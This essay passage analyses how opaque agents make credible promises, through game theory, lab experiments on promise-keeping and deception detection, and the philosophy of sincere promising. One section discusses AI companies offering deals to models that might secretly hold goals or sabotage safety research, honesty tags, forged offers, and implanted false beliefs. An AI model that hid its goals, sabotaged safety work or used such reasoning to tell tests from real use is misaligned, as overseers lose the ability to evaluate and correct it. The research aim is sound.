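Suppose the traveller often breaks down on the same road, and the driver will never again stop for him if he cheats her. Paying costs him $100 now but lets him get future lifts, each worth $900 to him after the fare. If the chance of another breakdown after each trip is *δ*, those future lifts are worth 900*δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average, which exceeds $100 when *δ* is more than 10%. In general, he should pay if *δ* is greater than *c*/*V*, so the chance of another breakdown matters here in the same way as the chance of detection did for a traveller who feared that the driver could see through him.

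This reasoning fails if everyone knows which trip will be the last. He will cheat on that trip, so the driver will refuse it. He then has nothing to lose by cheating on the trip before it, so she will refuse that one too, and so on back to the first.

Two 1982 papers offered a solution: *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both consider a chain store that fights its first few competitors at a loss to deter the rest. They show that a small doubt about the store's motives can be enough to make this worthwhile. If competitors think the store might be one that always fights, even a store that would otherwise avoid fighting has a reason to fight.

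Their method also works for promises. Suppose a selfish traveller will make exactly ten trips, each with a different driver who knows how he treated the earlier ones. At first the drivers think there is a 0.1% chance that he is incorruptible and always pays. The last driver will carry him only if she puts that chance at 20% or more, because a selfish traveller would certainly cheat her. The driver before her can accept 4%, because a selfish traveller might pay her to impress the last one. The required chance falls by a factor of five with each additional trip left, so with five trips left it is 0.032%, which is below the drivers' initial 0.1%. The selfish traveller pays on the first five trips and may cheat on the sixth. Even if he pays on the sixth, the seventh driver stops for him only one time in ten.

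His five payments are no evidence of his character, since a selfish traveller and an incorruptible one would both have made them. The fifth driver still puts the chance that he is incorruptible at one in a thousand, and she is right to carry him anyway.

Reputation makes a promise credible only if later promisees believe the witnesses to the promisor's past conduct, and the promisor cannot easily start again under a new name. It also fails when the promisor would gain more from a single betrayal than from all the business that would otherwise follow. For example, someone who has paid a hundred small fares has given little evidence that he would repay a very large loan.

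### Deposits, instalments and escrow

A traveller who will never meet the driver again can leave her a watch that is worth $150 to him, which he will pay $100 to get back. This binds him by outside means, because breaking his promise would cost him more than keeping it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can reveal it if the victim talks.

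Schelling also observes that the right to be sued is valuable, because someone who cannot be sued has trouble making promises that others will accept.

Deposits create a risk for the person who leaves them. If the watch is worth $150 to the driver as well, she would rather keep it than return it for $100. Oliver Williamson discussed this problem in *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983). The safest deposit is one that the giver treasures and the holder doesn't want, such as a family photograph. But a photograph will not compensate the driver if the traveller disappears, and she could demand $200 for it once they reach town.

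Paying in instalments reduces what either side can lose. Suppose they divide the journey into ten legs, each costing her $2 to drive, and he pays $10 after each one. She never risks more than $2, and a traveller who cheats early saves $10 but has to walk the rest of the way. He still has no selfish reason to pay for the last leg. If both of them reason far enough ahead, she won't drive that leg, so he won't pay for the one before it, and so on back to the first, as with a known last trip. Instalments also don't suit every exchange. Half a rescue may be worth nothing, and the release of a confined AI can't be split into ten parts.

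With escrow, a third party holds the fare and pays it to the driver when the traveller arrives. The driver no longer has to trust the traveller, but both have to trust the third party, who must be able to tell whether the driver has completed the trip. Parfit's traveller could not use escrow or instalments, because he has no money with him in the desert.

### Signals that cheats will not copy

An honest traveller might instead do something that a cheat would find too expensive. Wasting money will not work, because a cheat gains $1,000 from a free lift and would have to waste at least that much to be deterred. An honest traveller pays the fare and so gains only $900, which means a smaller waste would deter him.

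The signal has to be harder for cheats to send than for honest people. Michael Spence made this point about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided able people find it easier to get. For the traveller, the signal might be ten years' membership of a strict religious community that expels people for small dishonesties. An honest person might hardly notice the rules, while a cheat would have to give up many profitable opportunities to stay in.

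If such a signal cost an honest traveller $300 and a cheat $1,200, a driver who stopped only for people who sent it would pick up only honest travellers. Each honest traveller would still lose $300, which they would keep if the driver could read faces. The signal would also stop working once someone found a way to fake it for less than $1,000.

### Commitments that others can barely see

A deposit with a third party helps only if the driver knows about it. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a slight doubt can destroy the advantage of committing first.

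Suppose that before the driver arrives, the traveller can sign a pledge that would cost him a fortune if he failed to pay her. She then receives a report, right 99% of the time, on whether he has signed. If she is sure that he signs, she will treat a report that he has not signed as one of the 1% that are wrong and stop anyway, so he can save $100 by not signing. The only stable outcome in which both act predictably is that he does not sign and she never stops, as if she had received no report.

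Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If random choices are allowed, the traveller's case has another stable outcome. He signs about 96% of the time. She always stops after a favourable report, and stops about 90% of the time after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report leaves a 20% chance that he has signed, which is exactly her break-even point, so she is willing to choose at random. She refuses just often enough that signing and not signing are equally good for him. He can expect about $899, just under the $900 he would get if everyone could see the pledge. As the reports become more accurate, he comes closer to always signing.

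She pays attention to the report because he sometimes fails to sign. The outcome without lifts is still possible, and if both of them expect it, neither can escape it alone. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of which outcome players settle on when several are stable, and it favours the one in which commitment works. Bagwell's result therefore shows that the value of an imperfectly visible commitment depends on what each side expects of the other, as well as on how clearly the promisee can see, not that such a commitment is worthless.

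### An AI company's offers to its own models

An AI company may face these problems as the promisor, since its own models cannot read it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* explains why a company might want a model to believe an offer. A model may secretly have goals of its own but be too weak to gain much by pursuing them. The company could offer to spend money on those goals later if the model reveals them now, stops sabotaging safety research or points out security flaws. The model would have to act before the company did.

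A model would have good reasons to doubt a company's offer. Companies routinely test models in invented situations, and a generous offer could be another test. A customer could pose as the company. No law forbids defrauding a model, and its developer has selected, in one way or another, everything it has learned. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough proposal from a research organisation, sets out rules that a company could adopt to address these doubts. It develops an idea from Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, published by Redwood Research.

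Under the draft policy, the company would choose a pair of text markers, called honesty tags, and promise never to deceive a model intentionally with anything written between them, with two exceptions. Falsehoods may appear between tags in the text used for a model's initial training, and the company may test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained them to expect this. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and only when much depended on the model's trust. The company would filter the tags out of customers' messages and train models to tell real tags from lookalikes. It would also log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter.

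Without the tags, researchers could still test models with false statements. But the company would make sure that the models it sells know the policy and consider it when someone offers them a deal. It would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to versions that do not know the policy, except in some tests of models that must withstand any input. It would also state that it intends to compensate models harmed by helping it, especially those it had deceived, and would keep the data needed to do so. The draft does not firmly commit the company to paying.

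A tagged offer is more likely to be genuine than an untagged one. Suppose a model would lose 20 by accepting a fake offer and gain 80 by accepting a genuine one, the same stakes as the driver's. It should accept if more than 20% of such offers are genuine. If researchers make a hundred fake offers for every genuine one, a model that can't tell them apart should refuse, but tagged offers might be almost all genuine. Because the company would use the tags so rarely, though, even a few forgeries could outnumber the genuine tagged offers. If one conversation in a million contained a genuine tagged offer and one in 100,000 a forged one, only 9% of tagged offers would be genuine.

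The policy also relies on reputation. The company would promise not to punish whistleblowers, and it would train its models on internal records about the policy without filtering out violations. Finnveden adds that companies are more likely to keep public commitments, because breaking them is embarrassing. Outsiders also discuss public commitments online, and a model might recognise that a company could hardly have faked so much discussion. The discussion is a costly signal if it really is difficult to fake. Bonds play only a small part. Forethought suggests in a footnote that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties when it breaks the policy.

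### What the model cannot check

A dishonest company could publish the same policy, and the model has few ways to tell the difference. It can't inspect the log, and it learns about the quarterly reports from data the company supplied. Reputation normally depends on independent witnesses, but here the company controls what they can tell the model.

Cryptography doesn't solve the problem yet. A company could keep the tags secret and publish a hash, a short code computed from the tags that does not reveal them. A model that saw the tags could then check them against the hash. But as Forethought points out, the model would need an outside tool for this, and the company could fake the tool's answer. Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools.

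The draft also does not say how a company could change the policy or which parts are firmest. This matters because payment may come due years later, under different managers. One reader of *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* objected that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for governments or for humanity. Its author agreed and considers this one of the obstacles to such deals.

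The taxonomy presents a more hopeful view of whether a model could recognise a genuine offer. A model that does AI research inside a company needs mostly true beliefs about the field to be useful, so it should be able to estimate how hard any piece of evidence would be to fake. If faking the evidence would take more resources than honouring the deal, the model has good reason to believe the offer. This argument depends on the state of the technology, and researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs in a model, at moderate cost, by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. The taxonomy acknowledges that no current model has a source of information that its developers can't tamper with, and suggests halting some of the research on implanting false beliefs.

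Its preferred solution is to avoid long-term promises. The company would pay quickly, in a form that the model can check and the company cannot take back, with honesty policies as a backup. This would suit a model whose goals can be met cheaply and soon. It is less useful for a model with long-term goals, which might have to hold money for years in an account that the company opened for it.

Under other proposals, the model has to trust someone else. In *Making deals with early schemers*, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could establish whether the model had kept its side of the deal. In Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), a person would hold a legally enforceable claim against the company, and the model would rely on that person to act for it.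 The foundation suits a model that trusts institutions, while Nardo's scheme suits one that doubts the courts would side with an AI but trusts a particular person.

A company can also make up for weak credibility by offering more. If a model thinks it has a 25% chance of being paid, the offer must be worth four times what the model would accept from someone it fully trusted. But very large offers are less believable, just as a traveller's large offer is less believable when he doesn't haggle.

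### What companies have done so far

As of June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it has released or used heavily for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It had also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences. These commitments resemble the data-keeping part of Forethought's draft, but they would not help a model tell a real offer from a test. Anthropic said it was still weighing honesty with Claude against the need for artificial tests, and hoped to find ways to "help Claude trust us when it counts".

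Researchers' record of keeping promises to models is short and mixed. Finnveden describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal in exchange for revealing its disagreement with its training. The main promises were kept, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sleeper Agents*, a model confessed in a similar situation and nobody followed through, which Finnveden recommends against repeating.

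Promises to people matter too, because models learn about them from public text. In 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it releases powerful models, and dropped several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing this in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and so made future trust harder. A model deciding whether to believe a promise of payment in ten years would have reason to consider that.

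### Keeping a promise without meaning it

These devices can make an opaque agent's offer credible, but most of them work equally well whether or not the agent is honest. If the driver holds a photograph that the traveller treasures, she will probably get her $100 even if he had planned to slip away at the first traffic light. The selfish passenger on his ten trips pays the first five drivers while he waits for a good moment to cheat. A company that would owe heavy penalties for breaking its promise to pay a model has the same reason to pay whether or not its managers were sincere.

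A deposit makes it easier to be sincere. Unlike Parfit's traveller, someone who has left his photograph as a deposit can intend to pay, because he knows he will want it back. But his intention may depend entirely on the photograph. If it blew out of the car window on the way to town, a traveller who only wanted it back would no longer have a reason to pay. Costly signals can do better, but only if being honest makes them easier to send.

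## Experiments on promises that cannot be checked

Economists can recreate the hitchhiker's problem in a laboratory, without deposits, reputations or courts. Two strangers play a game once. One can say what he will do before he chooses in private. Most people who make such promises keep them, at least when keeping them costs only a few dollars.

### A promise to roll a die

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a game in which a broken promise could look like bad luck. The first player chose whether to trust the second. If she did not, each received $5. If she did, he could take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled for her, which gave her nothing on a one and $12 on any other number. A first player who received nothing was not told whether the second player had taken the $14 or the die had shown a one.

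A selfish second player takes the $14, and a first player who foresees this keeps her $5. Both would do better, with $10 each on average, if she trusted him and he chose to roll.

The players were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some sessions, second players could write any message they liked to the first players before playing. These messages raised the share of second players who chose to roll from 44% (20 of 45) to 67% (28 of 42), and the share of first players who trusted their partner from 56% to 74%. Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payment for not trusting to $7 each, which left less to gain from cooperation. Fewer second players rolled, but messages still raised the share by about as much, from 25% to 49%. When the first players wrote the messages instead, 39% of second players rolled, so hearing from a partner did not by itself make people more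 honest.

Of the 48 second players who wrote a promise or a statement of intent, 38 (79%) rolled, compared with 14 (33%) of the 43 who could have promised and did not. Part of this gap probably reflects who chose to promise. In the $7 version, only 16% of those who promised nothing rolled, a lower rate than when nobody could write. Some people who meant to take the $14 apparently preferred not to lie about it, so their silence was informative. The difference between sessions with and without messages, 22 to 24 percentage points, better measures the effect of being able to promise.

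These promises were credible, even though the first players could not see their partners' faces as they wrote, be sure that a promise had been broken, or punish anyone for breaking one. A first player who trusts her partner gets $10 on average if he rolls, so she gains from trusting him when the chance that he will roll is above 50% in the $5 version and above 70% in the $7 version. Players who had promised to roll did so 75% of the time in the $5 version and 83% of the time in the $7 version.

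### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion. On this theory, a person feels guilty when he gives someone less than he believes she expects. Suppose the second player believes that the first player puts the chance of his rolling at *τ*. She then expects 10*τ* dollars, and he disappoints her by that amount if he takes the $14. If each dollar of disappointment causes him guilt that he would pay *γ* dollars to avoid, he rolls when

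14 − 10*γτ* < 10, or equivalently *γτ* > 0.4.

A promise works by raising *τ*, which makes cheating feel worse. But the theory also implies that people are more likely to cheat a sceptical promisee than a trusting one. If the second player thinks she is 80% confident in him, he will roll if his *γ* is above 0.5. If he thinks she is only 20% confident, as a driver might be if she can break even when one passenger in five pays, his *γ* has to be above 2.

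To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the second players, after they had chosen, to guess what percentage of second players the first players had expected to roll, and paid them for accurate guesses. In the $5 version with messages, the average guess was 73% among those who had rolled and 45% among those who had not.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the choices might cause the guesses. Someone who is going to roll for another reason, such as kindness, may assume that others expect it of him. Every promise in the earlier experiment also raised the promisee's expectations, so the experiment could not show whether the promisor cared about the promise or the expectations. Vanberg's alternative explanation was that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

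Vanberg separated the two explanations by switching partners. The subjects were 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged short typed messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to decide. The choice was almost the same as before. The decider could take €14 and leave the other student nothing, or roll, which gave the decider €10 and the other student a five-in-six chance of €12. But in half of the pairs, the computer replaced the recipient with someone from another pair before the decider chose. The decider knew about the switch and could read the messages the new recipient had received. The recipient did not know, so a recipient who had been promised a roll had the same reason to expect payment with or without a switch.

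Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when the switch paired them with a stranger who had received a promise from someone else. The difference went the same way in all six sessions. A wish to avoid disappointing people would not by itself explain it, because the deciders' guesses about what the two groups of recipients expected were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A promise from someone else had almost no effect on the deciders, since they also rolled for 52% of the new recipients who had received no promise.

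Much of the honesty in these experiments had nothing to do with promises. About half of the students gave up €4 for a stranger they had promised nothing, and a promise raised that share by about 20 percentage points.

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) doubted that Vanberg had ruled out guilt about expectations. The deciders in the switched pairs had promised their new recipients nothing, and people may care only about expectations they have raised themselves. To test this, they varied the expectation while holding the promise constant.

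The subjects were 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A sender sent messages to a receiver, who could end the game, with $2 for each of them, or continue. If she continued, both learned which of two random devices would determine whether the sender could pay her. The "reliable" device gave him a five-in-six chance of being able to pay, and the "unreliable" one gave him a one-in-six chance. Only the sender learned the result. If he could pay, he chose to give up between $0 and $4 of his $14, in whole dollars, and the receiver got three times that amount. A receiver promised the full $12 could therefore expect an average of $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The experimenters asked senders to choose an amount for each device, assuming they could pay.

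Senders who had made a promise gave their partners an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Senders who had promised nothing gave less, about $4.56, and the amount did not differ significantly between the devices. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people feel guilty about disappointing others, but mainly when their own promise created the expectation.

Making payment five times as likely added only 60 cents to what promisors gave. Each promisor also chose for both devices side by side, and some may have felt they ought to give different answers. However, Ederer and Stremitzer cite another experiment that avoided this problem and found much the same. The claim that guilt depends on having promised is less secure, because the difference between the two devices was not significantly bigger for promisors than for people who had sent only idle chat. The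 recipients also learned at the end whether their partners had been able to pay, so they could recognise a broken promise, although they could do nothing about it.

Both explanations can be true. Vanberg changed who had made the promise while expectations stayed nearly the same, and Ederer and Stremitzer changed expectations while the promise stayed the same. People may dislike breaking their word, and dislike it more when someone is counting on them. Both sides accept that people may feel guilty when they break a promise, and Vanberg disputes only what causes the guilt.

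When a promisee cannot tell what the promisor will do, his motive for keeping the promise matters most if she has stopped expecting him to keep it. Once a driver no longer expects her fare, a traveller who cares about keeping his word still has a reason to pay her, but one who cares only about her expectations does not.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

Experiments can also test whether strangers recognise a cheat before he acts. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. After talking, the students predicted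 what the others would do, and were right 11 percentage points more often than chance.

That figure depends on what counts as chance. Frank and his colleagues compared their students with a random guesser who predicts cooperation as often as the students did. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) objects that this standard is too low. Suppose 70% of players cooperate and a random guesser predicts cooperation 80% of the time. She will be right 62% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time if she predicted cooperation for everyone. Belot and her colleagues say that Frank's students did no better than chance by that stricter standard.

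The stricter standard also has a drawback, because a simple count of correct guesses can hide the difference in how a driver treats payers and cheats, which is what matters to a promisor. Suppose 80% of travellers would pay, and a driver trusts 80% of the payers and 50% of the cheats. She is right 74% of the time, whereas she would be right 80% of the time if she trusted everyone. Her judgement still gives travellers a reason to be honest, because she stops for payers more often than for cheats.

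Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled Frank's experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own. The participants, about 700 in total, talked for 10 to 30 minutes before a game they knew was coming. The odds that a player expected cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, if players expected cooperation from half of the defectors, they would expect it from about 69% of the cooperators.

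The six results varied widely. One of the new experiments found no ability to predict. Another had an odds ratio of 4.0, and it was the only one of the six in which the players' choices were not anonymous. The researchers left out anyone who had announced that he would defect, because partners always believed such announcements. They are easy to believe because a player gains nothing by falsely claiming that he will defect.

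People seem to do worse when they don't know that they will have to judge. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes and only then learned about the game. They correctly guessed 109 of the 206 choices made towards them, and random guessing at the same rates would have given 108. Since 66% of the choices were cooperative, predicting cooperation every time would have given 136 correct guesses.

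The students seem to have judged others by themselves, since 87% of their guesses matched their own choice towards the same person. After Manson and colleagues controlled for the guesser's own choice, the students also tended to expect more cooperation from people who scored higher on a scale of callousness and manipulativeness. But high scorers were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common. Earlier research had suggested that crossed arms and face-touching were signs of a defector, but they predicted nothing in this experiment.

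Unlike in the hitchhiker's case, nobody in this experiment had a reason to lie during the conversation. The students had made no promises about the game and may have had no intention for others to detect. This experiment tests whether character shows in ordinary talk, while Frank's tests whether people can spot a false promise.

In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell found that students did worse than guesswork at choosing cooperative partners. The students sat in full view of each other. In the first five games, with partners assigned at random, most never cooperated. When students could then choose their partners, 18% of these constant defectors were picked by more than one person in the first set of experiments and 22% in the second, compared with 12% and 3% of the most cooperative students. Students also bid more for defectors when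 partners were auctioned. Fewer than 15 people in each set counted as highly cooperative, so the exact percentages mean little, but defectors were more popular in both sets. If drivers chose passengers this way, honest travellers would wait longer for a lift than dishonest ones.

### Promises on television

Game shows have much larger prizes, and the contestants have good reason to lie convincingly. In the Dutch show that Belot and colleagues studied, two finalists talked to each other and then secretly chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, each got half. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. Across 69 episodes, 43% of the finalists shared.

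Belot and colleagues showed recordings to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of how likely each finalist was to share. The average estimate was 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed. This difference may partly reflect what the observers knew about groups, since they correctly expected women to share more often than men.

Observers' ability to tell true promises from false ones depended on whether the host had prompted them. Finalists who promised to share without being asked were more likely to share, and observers became more confident in them, though not by enough. But observers couldn't tell which of these volunteers were honest. When the host unexpectedly asked finalists what they would do, they always promised to share. Making such a promise didn't predict sharing, but observers could tell which of these promises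 were true.

A driver might therefore learn something from whether a traveller offers to pay before she raises the subject, and might learn something different by asking him when he doesn't expect it. Unprompted offers would stop being informative if cheats learned to make them too.

The British show *Golden Balls* (2007–2009) ended with the same kind of choice, between "split" and "steal". Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, studied 430 of its contestants, who played for an average of £13,444. Although contestants almost always said they would split, 46% stole.

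People who watched 20 of the final conversations could barely tell who would steal. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy measured the viewers' skill as the chance that they would rank a randomly chosen stealer as more likely to steal than a randomly chosen splitter. The viewers scored 0.54, and guessing would score 0.50. A little practice of the kind Gauthier recommended, in which viewers learned the right answer after each clip, did not improve their score.

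An algorithm that analysed the contestants' faces, voices and words scored 0.71. Many contestants therefore gave themselves away in ways the viewers missed, which means that an agent's translucency depends on who is observing it. Some of the algorithm's advantage may have come from cues to group membership, since it measured vocal pitch and men stole more often than women.

A warning from the algorithm made viewers' predictions significantly more accurate when they saw it before a clip. The same warning had a much weaker effect when shown afterwards, because viewers had already made up their minds.

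The wording of a promise can also be a clue to whether it will be kept. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, in *Malleable Lies* (2019), found that contestants in more than 83% of the conversations said something about intending to split. Those who worded it so that they could later reinterpret it as true were more likely to steal. Like the silent players in Santa Barbara, these contestants seem to have wanted the benefits of a promise without telling an outright lie. A promisee could therefore ask for a plain "yes", although someone willing to lie will still say it.

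### How readable people are

Research on lying in general gives similar figures. Belot and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij in which people without special training told truth from lies with about 54% accuracy on average. Paul Ekman, the driver in one early version of the hitchhiker's story, reported accuracy only 3 points above chance in a well-known study with Maureen O'Sullivan. Later work by Ekman and others found that secret service agents and some other professionals do better.

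On average, then, ordinary people are slightly translucent to strangers, though some conversations reveal nothing. By the traveller's threshold, if a driver is 54% accurate about both payers and cheats, honesty is worthwhile when the fare is below about 15% of the lift's value. The pooled result of Sparks and colleagues would raise that limit to about 27% if drivers trusted half of the cheats. Neither result comes close to the threefold difference that constrained maximizers need in the example from Gauthier's theory.

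People in the promise experiments were much more honest than this slight translucency would explain. The promisors in Santa Barbara, Jena and Los Angeles wrote their messages, so no blush or tone of voice could give them away, yet most of those in Santa Barbara and Jena kept their word. They may have brought a habit of honesty from daily life, where others can sometimes see through them, or they may have disliked breaking promises.

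### Small sums and similar people

In the experiments where nobody could detect a broken promise, keeping it cost $4 or €4. The game shows had prizes hundreds or thousands of times larger, but the contestants broke their promises in front of a television audience. None of these studies shows what people do when they could gain a large sum by secretly breaking a promise.

The high rate of stealing on *Golden Balls* doesn't settle this either. Contestants chose without knowing what the other would do, and a contestant who kept a promise to split got nothing if the other stole. Some may have broken their promises because they expected the other contestant to steal. Parfit's traveller doesn't have that reason, since the driver has already done her part.

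The promisors and promisees in the laboratory were also alike. They were students at the same university, they had grown up among people who expect promises to be kept, and about half of those in Jena were willing to give money to a stranger without having promised anything. A promisee can rely on the rates from these experiments only if she has reason to think her promisor resembles those students. She can learn little from them about a promisor with a different upbringing, or with none.

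The promises also fell due within about an hour, so promisors had little time to change their minds. The experimenters recorded what promisors wrote and did, but did not ask them, as they wrote, whether they intended to keep their promises. A student who promised to roll and then rolled may have meant it all along, or may have lied and then found, when he could have taken $14, that he didn't want to be a cheat.

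## Saying a promise and meaning it

Whether someone means a promise depends on their state of mind when they make it. What they do later cannot prove it either way, because people sometimes keep promises they never meant and break promises they did mean.

The philosopher John Searle gave a well-known account of that state. *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a summary of his theory, lists five rules for promising. The promise must be about something the speaker will do later. The listener must prefer that the speaker do it, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway. Under the sincerity rule, he must intend to do it. Under the essential rule, his words count as taking on an obligation to do it.

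A traveller who says "I promise to pay" with no intention of paying breaks the sincerity rule, but the driver can still hold him to his word. Searle therefore treats an insincere promise as a real promise. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* argues instead that there is no promise without the intention. Searle's usage suits the driver better, because otherwise she would have to know what the traveller intended before she could tell whether he owed her anything. Searle also holds that the point of a promise is to undertake an obligation, and that its definition doesn't require any particular effect on the listener, so a promise the driver doesn't believe is still a promise.

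Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, sets a stricter condition for what he calls "assurances", which do more than express an intention but do not invoke the moral duties that go with promises. A person gives a sincere assurance only if he intends to honour it and believes that he will. Suppose the traveller has promised to pay ten drivers, meant it every time, and lost his resolve in town four times. He now intends to pay an eleventh. His intention satisfies Searle's rule, but he meets Gauthier's condition only if he also believes he will pay.

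The philosopher Berislav Marušić also holds that to promise sincerely, a person must believe he will do what he promises. Gava's *Marušić on the conditions for promising and deciding* presents the argument as a comparison between promises and plain statements. Nobody can sincerely say "I will pay" without believing that he will pay, and someone who promises to pay is saying at least that much.

### Lies, changes of mind and self-deception

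A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If the traveller says he has $1,000 in the bank when he knows he has $12, he is lying, though he may still intend to pay by borrowing from his sister. A promise is insincere if the speaker does not intend to keep it. Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, does not distinguish the two and describes a "lying or insincere promise" as one that the agent plans from the beginning not to carry out.

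That is usually right, since a traveller who says "I will pay" while planning to run also says something he believes is false. But a traveller who plans to run and expects the driver to catch him believes he will end up paying, so his promise is insincere even though he believes what he predicts. Another traveller says "yes" to get into the car and puts off thinking about the money. He isn't planning to cheat, but he hasn't formed an intention to pay either, so he too breaks Searle's rule.

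A traveller who intends and expects to pay, then changes his mind in town, has deceived nobody. Gauthier allows that such a change can be reasonable, for example if the traveller finds circumstances he could not have foreseen or if his values have altered. But the traveller cannot plan the change, because if he thinks in the desert, "I'll intend to pay now and drop the idea at the city limits", he does not intend to pay.

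Self-deception is harder to classify. Suppose a habitual cheat badly wants the lift. He dwells on the few debts he has paid, puts the others out of his mind, and by the time the driver winds down her window, he intends to pay and believes that he will. His promise is then sincere by either standard. But he believes it because he wants the lift, and he may stop believing it once he has had the lift.

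### Promising against the evidence

If sincerely promising to do something requires believing that you will do it, many ordinary promises seem either insincere or irrational. In the 3:16 AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić considers someone whose partner is leaving to fight in a war and who wonders whether to promise to wait. She knows that people often break such promises, say, two-thirds of the time. If she believes what the evidence suggests, she thinks there is a good chance that she won't wait, so she seems insincere in saying that she will. If she believes that she will wait, she seems irrational. Either way she may mislead her partner, which seems irresponsible.

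Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that she need not be any of these things. When an action is up to someone, their reasons for doing it partly determine whether they can rationally believe they will do it. A bystander can only predict whether she will wait, but she has to decide, and if she has excellent reasons to wait, she can rationally believe that she will, even though a neutral observer would doubt it. Marušić says the same of a professor with a dismal record of procrastination who considers promising to write a review, provided that he takes his record seriously in deciding what to do.

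D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that a responsible person in this position promises only to try. A friend whose car often won't start should promise to try to reach the station by five, so that the passenger can make other plans. An Olympic athlete whose daughter demands a gold medal can promise to try and still be fully committed. The obstacle can also be the promisor's own will, as when a child who knows herself well promises in the confessional to try never to lie again. The wartime lover's promise does not go against her evidence if she has a plan that other people lacked, or good grounds for thinking her relationship unusual. If she has nothing of the kind, D'Cruz and Kalef think it is wrong of her to let her partner rely on her. They make an exception for emergencies, such as when a frightened child will jump from a burning building only if someone promises outright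 to catch her.

Marušić had anticipated this proposal and argued that a promise to try either commits the lover to resisting temptation, in which case it goes against the evidence just as much as a promise to wait, or commits her to too little. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, adds that when an act is entirely up to the promisor, a promise to try is always wrong, because it disguises a choice as something that circumstances might prevent. It can also place an unfair burden on the promisee. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, takes a middle position, holding that promising against the evidence is wrong but that people's evidence supports their important promises more often than the puzzle suggests.

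A traveller who worries that the cash machine may be empty can reasonably promise to try to pay. If he worries instead that he will prefer to keep the money, promising to try gives him an excuse in advance, and the driver could never show that he hadn't tried. D'Cruz and Kalef concede that it is very hard to know whether someone has done his utmost. A traveller who doubts his own willingness to pay would do better to tell the driver that he has paid six drivers out of ten. If she believes him, and she breaks even when one passenger in five pays, that is enough to get him the lift.

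Marušić may be right that a promisor's reasons can entitle him to be confident that he will pay. But the promisee, like any other bystander, doesn't decide whether he pays, so she has to go by his record and by what she knows of people like him.

### The toxin puzzle

Marušić's lover has good reasons to do what she promises, but Parfit's traveller, once he is in town, has no selfish reason to pay and would save $1,000 by not paying. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this difficulty in a story without a promise.

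A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can still change your mind about drinking the toxin after that.

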